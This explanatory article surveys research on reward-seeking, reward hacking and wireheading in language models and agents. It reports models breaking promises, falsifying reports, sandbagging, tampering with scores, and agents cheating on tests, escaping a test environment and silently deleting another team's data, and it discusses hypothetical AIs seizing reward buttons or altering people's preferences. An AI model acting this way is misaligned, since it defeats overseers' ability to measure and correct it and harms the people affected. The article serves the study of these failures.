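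Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each fictional belief, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents might describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to one style of Python code. They never show an AI system adopting the style, because the fine-tuned model might then simply imitate it.

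Changing a model's belief about what the grader prefers isn't enough to show whom the model is trying to please. If it learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, and starts using them instead of loops, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users would like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

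The team solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f)

R is the share of answers that contain the feature f, here comprehensions. The gap is 100 percentage points if the model always follows the grader, −100 if it always follows users, and 0 if it ignores both. To average over several features, the team converted each rate to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), so that a feature whose rate was close to 0% or 100% could still show a change.

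To test the measure, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always matched the party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, had a gap of 81 points against users. In three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The team attributes this to that version rather than the measure, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well.

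### Reward-seeking during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved snapshots, from a reinforcement learning run that developed the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training. The team made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, covering three matters of coding style and every pair of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They then gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

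On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the first checkpoint to the last. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and partly uncertain on two other sets of tasks, one of them made up of realistic programming exercises.

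Choices between single and double quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The new documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then can't complete its coding task without it. The model broke its promise at these rates:

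| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewards honesty, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% over training, which on its own would suggest that the model had become more trustworthy. The other column shows how much of the late checkpoint's honesty depended on the grader. In a second test, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

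The differences between the rates in the table matter more than the rates themselves. Fine-tuning on either set of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, probably because both sets discuss honesty and promises so much. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before fine-tuning.

Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the files that tested their programs. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had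 developed the stronger tendency to cheat.

The fictional documents didn't mention editing test files, so the cheating models had probably learned something broader than one trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that a model can instead learn to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, regardless of the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

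### How much the measurement can bear

The evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Fine-tuning also creates a new model, and the team didn't compare the fine-tuned models with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. If the documents made one party sound more authoritative than another, the absolute gaps would be biased, but this couldn't easily explain why the gaps grew between checkpoints. The team also examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, along with several other possible explanations, and found none that accounted for the increase.

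A small gap is particularly hard to interpret because it could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents did not work. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and in some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned.

Critics have also pointed out that o3 had not been through safety training. OpenAI's released models learn to give priority to their developer's policies, so o3 might have sided with the leadership more often after that training. The leadership's supposed wishes were also odd, since few executives have strict policies on quotation marks. Neither point fully explains the results, because the honesty test used a more plausible conflict and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which had been through safety training, still favoured the grader by 33 points. The study also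 measures only behaviour, so it doesn't identify what inside the network responds to the grader.

It also doesn't show whether faulty graders or ties made o3 more reward-seeking. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines the same run and reports that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low during training. If little hacking went unnoticed, the model mostly became more attentive to the grader in tasks where pleasing the grader and doing the work came to the same thing. That would fit ties (the plateau) better than faulty graders (the peak).

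### Safety training that changes only what it grades

Once a model has learned to follow its grader, safety training adds another grader. The model's scores would improve whether it came to share the values behind the new scores or learned only what the new grader rewards and in which situations.

A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Højmark and colleagues cite, found that models that had learned to hack their rewards in training also misbehaved in other ways. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the models look aligned in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Testing them only with chat prompts would have missed the problem.

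In research published in August 2026, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no misaligned behaviour when they ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the o3 checkpoints, possibly because so little hacking had succeeded during that run.

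They use the word *metagaming* for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of the model. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment tasks. They then compared the late checkpoint with the released model, which had also had safety training:

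| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Answering badly on purpose, because good scores would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The first row may show a success for safety training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya say in their OpenAI post that they can't yet distinguish a model that has learned to act well for good reasons from one that has stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use; the researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

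Looking inside the network can reveal some awareness that doesn't appear in a model's output. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, but most of the changes were in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misbehaviour. A model can represent its grader without having worse intentions when the grader is absent.

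### Cheating rates in late 2026

Several groups published tests of cheating in the second half of 2026, with very different results. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That month, OpenAI agents also escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

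Also in July, the security company Dreadnode published a test of 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading the answer from the test's own files. Strict instructions not to cheat, with a list of forbidden methods and a warning of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

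By December the rates for some of the newest models were much lower. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, for 20 models. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes it, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. These are some of the rates, including three that come from InternetUA's account:

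| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the three may differ in size and purpose as well as age. The drop may be just as large at OpenAI. In June, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. GPT-6.2 Sol has one of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table, but the two organisations used different tests, so their figures can't be used to calculate the drop.

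Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. In Gray Swan's scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated equally often. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on an unfinished benchmark from another group, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. peralice, a pseudonymous author, at first took some of Fable 5.2's cheating for grading errors, but then found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the differences mattered. A grader that relied on the model's descriptions would have recorded those runs as honest.

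A lower total can also hide a change in how models cheat. In Kouremetis's experiment, the instructions made models search the web less, but a larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the test's infrastructure. The instructions increased cheating in four of the 22 models.

### What a low rate leaves open

Test awareness has risen along with the new models' scores. The UK AI Security Institute finds that models very often consider that they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator examine its models' internal activity during automated audits, while a judge scored whether test awareness had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how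 this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

Without that estimate, very different models can fit the same test result. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model takes its situation for a test. Let c₁ be its cheating rate in those runs and c₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₀

Suppose model A cheats in 1% of runs, whether or not it classifies them as tests. Model B never cheats in runs it classifies as tests and cheats in 30% of all others. If B recognises 97% of tests, it cheats in 0.03 × 30% = 0.9% of them, slightly less often than A. If B misclassifies only 10% of its ordinary work as tests, it cheats in 0.9 × 30% = 27% of ordinary runs, while A still cheats in 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make both measured rates more precise without revealing this difference in ordinary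 work.

For the same reason, a fall in the measured rate from one model to the next could come from a lower c₀, which would help users, or from a higher a, which wouldn't. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them during training, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar item as a test.

A small experiment by peralice tested whether agents cheat less when told that they are being evaluated. It gave them a task that tempts agents to cheat, with a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The added sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Even without the sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1. That difference might reflect better conduct, or Fable 5.2 might have recognised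 some of the tests without being told.

The author calls the work very tentative, after only a couple of days of research on one task. Even if the result holds up, it has two possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may behave better because it expects a grader to penalise cheating, as model B would. Or it may have inferred from the sentence that the people running the task care about how it gets the result, and responded to their wishes. Højmark and colleagues removed this ambiguity by putting the grader and users in conflict.

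Their method could in principle distinguish model A from model B, because making the models believe that the grader rewards cheating would change only B's behaviour. They are unsure whether it will keep working, because a more capable model might recognise that someone has altered its beliefs and suppress the behaviour that would reveal its real preferences.

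## Wireheading as an end point of optimisation

A reward-seeking assistant has to produce something its grader likes. If it could write its own score, it could earn full reward without producing anything useful. Taking control of the reward signal like this is one form of wireheading. In the other form, a machine changes people so that they report satisfaction however badly things go for them. The word goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept pressing a button to stimulate themselves and neglected food and sleep.

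Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that measures its reward. The boat in CoastRunners was not wireheading, because the game counted its points correctly, and a better scoring rule would have fixed the problem. If an agent can overwrite its score, changing the scoring rule doesn't help, so designers have to keep the score out of the agent's reach or build an agent that has no reason to overwrite it.

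### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau described the *delusion box*, a hypothetical device that sits between an agent and its environment and lets the agent turn any observation into any other. They argued that a reinforcement learning agent would choose to use the box, because the box can supply the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while the agent would average less than 1 without it. Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that they stated their arguments formally but didn't prove them completely.

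The agent can have reason to search for a box without knowing that one exists. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.8 per step by working, and estimates a 1% chance that 100 steps of searching, during which it receives nothing, would find a box. Searching means giving up a reward of 80, and finding a box would add 0.2 to the reward for every remaining step. The search therefore increases the agent's expected total reward if it expects to run for more than 40,000 further steps.

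Replacing reward with another objective may not prevent wireheading. Ring and Orseau predicted that agents that try to reach a goal quickly would also use the box, since it can show them the goal at once. They expected the same of agents that try to predict their observations because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, the box's output is more predictable than the world. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge of unfamiliar environments, which they expected wouldn't use the box consistently. Hibbard considered that objective too specialised to protect the variety of agents that people might want to build.

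### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can corrupt its reward. The first is to change the reward function, usually a computer program, or the feedback that trains it. The second is to feed the function false information, as the delusion box does.

Their running example is a gridworld where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, so each diamond there should earn 1 and each rock should cost 1. But the agent can step on a tile that switches the value of a rock from −1 to +1. With one diamond and two rocks on the board, two of its plans compare as follows:

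| Plan | Score by the reward function in force at delivery | Score by the present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver only the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Switch the value of rocks, then deliver everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it compares the scores in the middle column and tampers. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function compares the scores in the last column and delivers only the diamond. It may predict correctly that tampering would bring a reward of 3, but its choice depends only on where the rocks and diamonds end up. Better planning doesn't change that comparison. The agent also can't gain by altering its present reward function, which is already fixed by the time it acts.

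Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ is the reward function in force then. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, while an agent that judges future states by its current reward function maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the second approach in 2007 for programs that could rewrite their own code.

The change has a side effect when the present reward function is wrong. Suppose it rewards gathering rocks, and a person on the board will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees the effect will avoid the person, because the correction would make it stop gathering rocks, which is bad according to its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe another version of the agent that plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the person or touch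 the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. However, it also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents.

These results depend on assumptions about what else the reward function affects. If other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans for such changes might also make one to see how a person reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful.

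Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't remove the motive to use a delusion box. If the present function scores camera images, it already gives full marks to a picture of diamonds taped over the lens. Hibbard proposes applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that has taped a picture over its lens still needs an accurate model of what it will see when the picture comes off, so its beliefs can still include the fact that there are no diamonds. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must be able to interpret those beliefs correctly, and that some observations must reveal whether the agent has done the task.

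In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He foresees that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or the people close to him, and he judges that result bad by his present motives.

### Is wireheading a local or a global optimum?

Such arguments describe how designers could build an agent that plans. Developers of current language models mostly train a policy and see what it does, so they also need to know where ordinary training would lead.

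Africa and Ting prove that the best possible policy tampers at every step if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action always earns 1, and no honest action earns more than r on average, where r is less than 1. Tampering now and then acting optimally is worth at least 1 − r more than acting honestly now and then acting optimally, because the honest action doesn't lead to a more valuable future. For example, if honest work earns at most 0.9, the advantage of tampering is at least 0.1, however much the agent values the future.

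Under these conditions, wireheading is a global optimum of the reward. The search may stall earlier, at honest behaviour that earns less, and would have to leave that behaviour to reach wireheading. Wider search and more exploration can help a system escape a bad local optimum, but they would also expose it to wireheading, because training can't reinforce tampering until the system has sampled it.

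adamShimi (2020), in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, recommends taking any feared failure and asking how a local search could arrive at it. His example is a system whose loss falls when a camera sees his friend Tom smile. It could cheat by putting a photo of Tom smiling in front of the camera. Small changes to this behaviour would raise the loss sharply, so a search that found it would probably stay. Using a photo is also simpler than making somebody smile, and adamShimi concludes that many starting points probably lead to it and that such failures should be common.

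The steep sides explain why a search would stay at the photo better than why it would get there. If a photo just outside the camera's view brings no reward, training gets no signal to move it closer. A robot might find the trick by accident if it often waves flat objects in front of its camera, but probably not if it keeps its hands still. By contrast, a language model that grades its own work only has to write a higher number, and each increase brings more reward.

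### Turner's case that reward is not the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues, mainly about policy gradient methods, that reinforcement learning shapes an agent's behaviour without usually making reward its goal. Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing images of rubbish and bins as it does this, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. Training doesn't strengthen plans to press the button, because the robot hasn't made any. If the robot later works out what the button does, nothing in its past training makes pressing it attractive.

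Training favours the agents that get the most reward, but Turner argues that these need not be agents that pursue reward, because training equally favours everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, a robot that pursues clean floors and one that pursues reward score the same. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without making it people's main goal.

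Theorems that guarantee an agent will learn the highest-reward policy don't show that real agents will wirehead, because they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner says that, by the same logic, a learning algorithm could force people to become drug addicts. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An intelligent agent that already pursued clean floors might avoid pressing its reward button because it could foresee that doing so would train it to do something else. But if a robot pressed the button by accident before it could foresee this, training would reinforce the press. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the robot until it understands what pressing it does.

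Turner's argument is strongest when reward and the completed task always coincide. Real graders make mistakes that a reward-seeking model can exploit, and Højmark and colleagues' measurements of o3 suggest that training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. That sensitivity alone does not make the model a *reward optimiser*, which Turner defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A model can learn to do what its grader rewards without ever trying to overwrite the score.

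Language models weaken another part of the argument. The robot began without any idea of reward, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and wireheading before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore produce plans about reward early enough for training to reinforce them. Turner's essay did not analyse this case, and he has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022. The wider dispute remains open. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner about a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms make reward a goal.

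### Byrnes on agents that plan

Unlike Turner's robot, the agents Byrnes considers in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* have a built-in ability to plan. Such an agent learns a model of the world and a *value function*, which estimates how much reward a plan will lead to. The agent acts on the plans with the highest estimates. When the actual reward differs from the estimate, training adjusts the value function.

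Byrnes agrees with Turner that this agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1, and later learns that a certain brain signal accompanies the same reward. The sweets already predict the reward correctly, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and training has nothing to correct. The value function keeps the first good predictor, and the child goes on wanting sweets, not brain signals. If somebody then stimulated the child's brain directly and produced a reward of 5, the error would be 4, and the value function would change. The agent is therefore protected from wanting reward itself only until it tries something that gives more reward than it expects.

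He also distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which competes with other desires, from a strong one, which excludes them. Most people seem to have only the weak kind, since they like to feel good but care about other things too. He expects the same in artificial agents of this type, because training would give credit to many things that precede a reward.

*The alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2022), part of a series on AI modelled on the brain, describes a dilemma for designers. If an agent's value function predicts reward perfectly, it will give a very high rating to a plan to break into the reward system and set the reward to its maximum, and the agent will carry out the plan. If it predicts reward imperfectly, the agent is pursuing something other than what the reward specifies. Byrnes concludes that designers should sometimes want the value function to be wrong, because correcting one that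 underrates the break-in plan would make the agent more dangerous.

Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* considers what would happen if people deliberately rewarded such an agent by pressing a button. A few presses should be enough to make it seek more, if it can see the button, already understands the world fairly well and has no stronger source of reward. Similarly, a person who has eaten one delicious meal can book a table and find the right bus back to the restaurant, whereas the Go program AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to learn.

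Planning can therefore find steps that local search can't. If training rewards the agent when somebody presses a button, the agent can then work out how to get more presses, including by stealing the button, even if it never managed to do so during training. While people control the button, the agent may do useful work in exchange for presses. Byrnes suggests that if it became powerful enough, it might seize the button, or drug or brainwash people so that they wanted to keep pressing it.

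Byrnes quotes a scheme from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that would make seizing the rewards worse for an AI than cooperating. The AI would receive a series of secret codes, the first worth 99% of all the utility it could ever gain, the next worth 99% of what was left, and so on. Its keepers would destroy the codes at any sign of rebellion. Suppose the AI expects a risk of at least 2% of losing everything if it rebels, and below 1% if it cooperates. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.98, while the next code alone makes cooperating worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. This small margin depends on the AI trusting people to hand over the codes. Bostrom also assumed that designers could give an AI exactly the goal they chose. Byrnes doubts that they can, but thinks that training an agent to want the codes would save the core idea. He still considers the codes only marginally better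 than a button on a wall.

### Experiments on tampering and self-grading

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a reward, and then tested them on a task where they could edit the code that computed it. The most heavily trained model edited that code in fewer than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's view that models don't readily tamper, even after they have learned other kinds of cheating. But the researchers didn't reward the tampering. Even at a rate of one in 5,000, tampering would have a 92% chance of occurring at least once in a training run with 12,800 attempts, and training could then make it more common.

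Africa and Ting studied a form of tampering that a model can hardly fail to find. They trained two openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and used a basic policy gradient method. In two of the three conditions the model also graded its own answer, but the grade affected the reward in only one of them. The table gives the results for summaries, where "accuracy" is a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary and grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy:

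| Condition | Source of the reward | Grade inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | External score | No self-grade |
| Honest | External score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external score, both were about 0.20. The last two rows are the most important comparison because the model received the same prompts in both conditions. The model already graded itself too highly when its grade had no effect, and letting the grade set the reward increased that inflation by about 0.37.

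The summaries were poor because, once a model always gives itself the top grade, its reward no longer depends on the summary and training has no direction in which to improve it. Training doesn't reward bad summaries either, so a model could keep doing good work. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades. The results also don't show that either model had adopted reward as a goal, since writing a high number was easy to reinforce and neither model had to plan anything to learn it.

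Inflation was about 0.20 for film reviews, much lower than for summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work on an ambiguous task has a lower expected reward, so the certain reward for a high grade becomes attractive earlier in training. They also warn that keeping self-grades out of the reward may not prevent inflation in models that understand their situation. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers release it.

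*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, tested language models in four "vulnerability games" with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model could alter an exposed field that held its score. In another, it could overstate its confidence in its answers. The other two rewarded behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests, and copying text to raise an automatic measure of quality. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

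In some cases, the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the exploits became more common, so a developer watching for the collapse in accuracy that Llama showed would have missed them. Some exploits also carried over to other tasks to a limited extent, and passed to other models trained on an exploiting model's outputs. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned from another model's outputs.

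These experiments show that a model doesn't need unusual intelligence or a prior interest in reward to find the loophole. But they make the loophole easy to find, so we can't infer from them how often models would find one in ordinary training.

### The happiness maximiser

A machine can also control its reward by changing the people who provide it. Suppose its goal is to make people report as much happiness as possible. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an extreme example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. Most people find this repulsive because it lacks things such as variety and growth. The happiness in that example is real, but a machine that maximised reports could do even worse, since people might report happiness they didn't feel.

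A small example with two features shows how such a machine could get stuck. Let q be people's quality of life, which the machine can set to 2, 4, 6 or 8 out of 10. Let a be how far it has altered people to make them report satisfaction, from 0 to 3. Each level of alteration closes a third of the gap between people's quality of life and a perfect report:

report = q + a(10 − q)/3

| | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 6 | q = 8 |
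|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| a = 1 | 4.7 | 6 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| a = 2 | 7.3 | 8 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| a = 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A machine that changes one feature by one level at a time starts at the top left. Improving people's lives would raise their reported happiness from 2 to 4, but altering the people slightly would raise it to 4.7. Steepest hill climbing therefore chooses alteration, three times in a row. It ends at the bottom left, where people report 10 and their quality of life is still 2. No step of any size would raise reported happiness further. Reducing the alteration would lower it to 7.3, and improving people's lives would leave it at 10.

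The bottom row is a plateau for quality of life. If improving lives took any effort that the machine could instead use to secure its high reports, quality of life would be in the same position as the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which fall to their minimum.

People might resist the first small alteration. Suppose they notice it at a = 1 and report 3 points less, but no longer object by a = 2. Starting from the top left, the machine now improves people's lives until q is 8, then stops because slight alteration would lower reports from 8 to 5.7. This local optimum of the proxy protects people from the global one only because they still object to small changes. They may not object to flattery or habit-forming entertainment. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

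A machine that plans ahead can cross the gap by accepting a lower report now for higher ones later. Starting from q = 8, it would get reports of 5.7, 9.3 and 10 over the next three steps if it altered people, a total of 25, compared with 24 if it left them alone. A machine that looked only one or two steps ahead would leave them alone. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended optimising over longer periods to protect long-term wellbeing, but a longer period also increases what a machine can gain by changing people first and getting their approval later.

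### Why altered people stop correcting the machine

In an ordinary case of overoptimisation, people can complain. If a recommendation service makes its users miserable, some will say so, and its developers can change the proxy. Let the strength of people's complaints be the gap between their report and 10. In the example, the gap is

10 − report = (10 − q)(1 − a/3)

At q = 2, complaints fall from 8 to 5.3, then 2.7 and then 0 as the alteration increases, although nobody's life has improved. The reports also become less informative. An extra point of quality of life raises the report by a full point in unaltered people and by a third of a point at a = 2. In fully altered people (a = 3), it has no effect, so a developer could not tell good lives from bad ones by comparing their reports.

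Asking people whether they want to go back may not help either. If they answer according to their altered preferences, they would probably refuse, because the first step back would take them from 10 to 7.3. Their feedback would then help keep the alteration in place. More frequent surveys or a more accurate reward model would only measure that refusal better.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy for tampering suggests that a machine should judge plans by people's present preferences. Altering people to report 10 then gains nothing, because by their present standards life is still only as good as q. But people's preferences also change in ways they welcome. Suppose an evening of pop music is worth 6 to someone and an evening of opera is worth 3, but a course of lessons would raise opera to 9. Lessons followed by opera are worth 9 by the person's later preferences but only 3 by their present ones,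 so a machine that uses present preferences should never offer them. But a machine that uses later preferences could do even better by making staring at a wall worth 10 to the person.

Another option is to use the preferences people would have had if the machine had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that estimate their reward function in this way. Such an agent has no incentive to manipulate people's preferences, but it may ignore genuine changes of mind that wouldn't have happened under the harmless policy. In the example, a person who came to love opera through the machine's lessons would keep getting pop music.

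Carroll and colleagues examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They model people's reward functions as changing over time and open to influence by an AI system, and show that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compare eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and find that each one either tends to permit undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

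What counts as a bad local optimum also depends on which of these definitions is used. The state at the bottom left of the table is as good as possible by the altered people's own preferences, but no other state in the table gives them a worse life by the preferences they had before they were altered.

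## Limiting how far a proxy is optimised

Because unhackable proxies are rare, Skalse and colleagues concluded that developers must restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation, or stop relying on optimised rewards. Restricting policies or limiting optimisation means accepting a lower proxy score to reduce the risk of overoptimisation, like stopping at option 6 in the ten-option row instead of continuing to option 9. Developers can't see true value during training, so they need some other sign that the proxy is becoming unreliable.

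### The KL penalty

The usual sign is distance from a reference policy π₀, normally the model before reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, training maximises

average proxy score − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here D is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the answers x that the trained policy π gives, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy π₀. If the policy can give any probability to any answer, the best policy makes π(x) proportional to π₀(x) × e^(U(x)/β), where U(x) is the proxy score. An answer that is rare under the reference policy therefore becomes common if its proxy score is high enough.

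Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10 points more than the others, which all score the same. With β at 2, the best policy gives that answer 0.015% of the time. With β at 1, the figure is 2.2%, and with β at 0.5 it is 99.8%. A modest change in β can determine whether the penalty works, and the proxy score does not show when it has failed.

In experiments on models that learned to write overlong answers, *ODIN* (2024) found that a stricter penalty (a larger β) stopped the excess length but also kept the model close to its starting point and lowered its win score. The penalty's benefit also depends on the proxy being unreliable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but that the policy did better without it when the reward model was pessimistic, meaning designed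 not to overestimate unfamiliar answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

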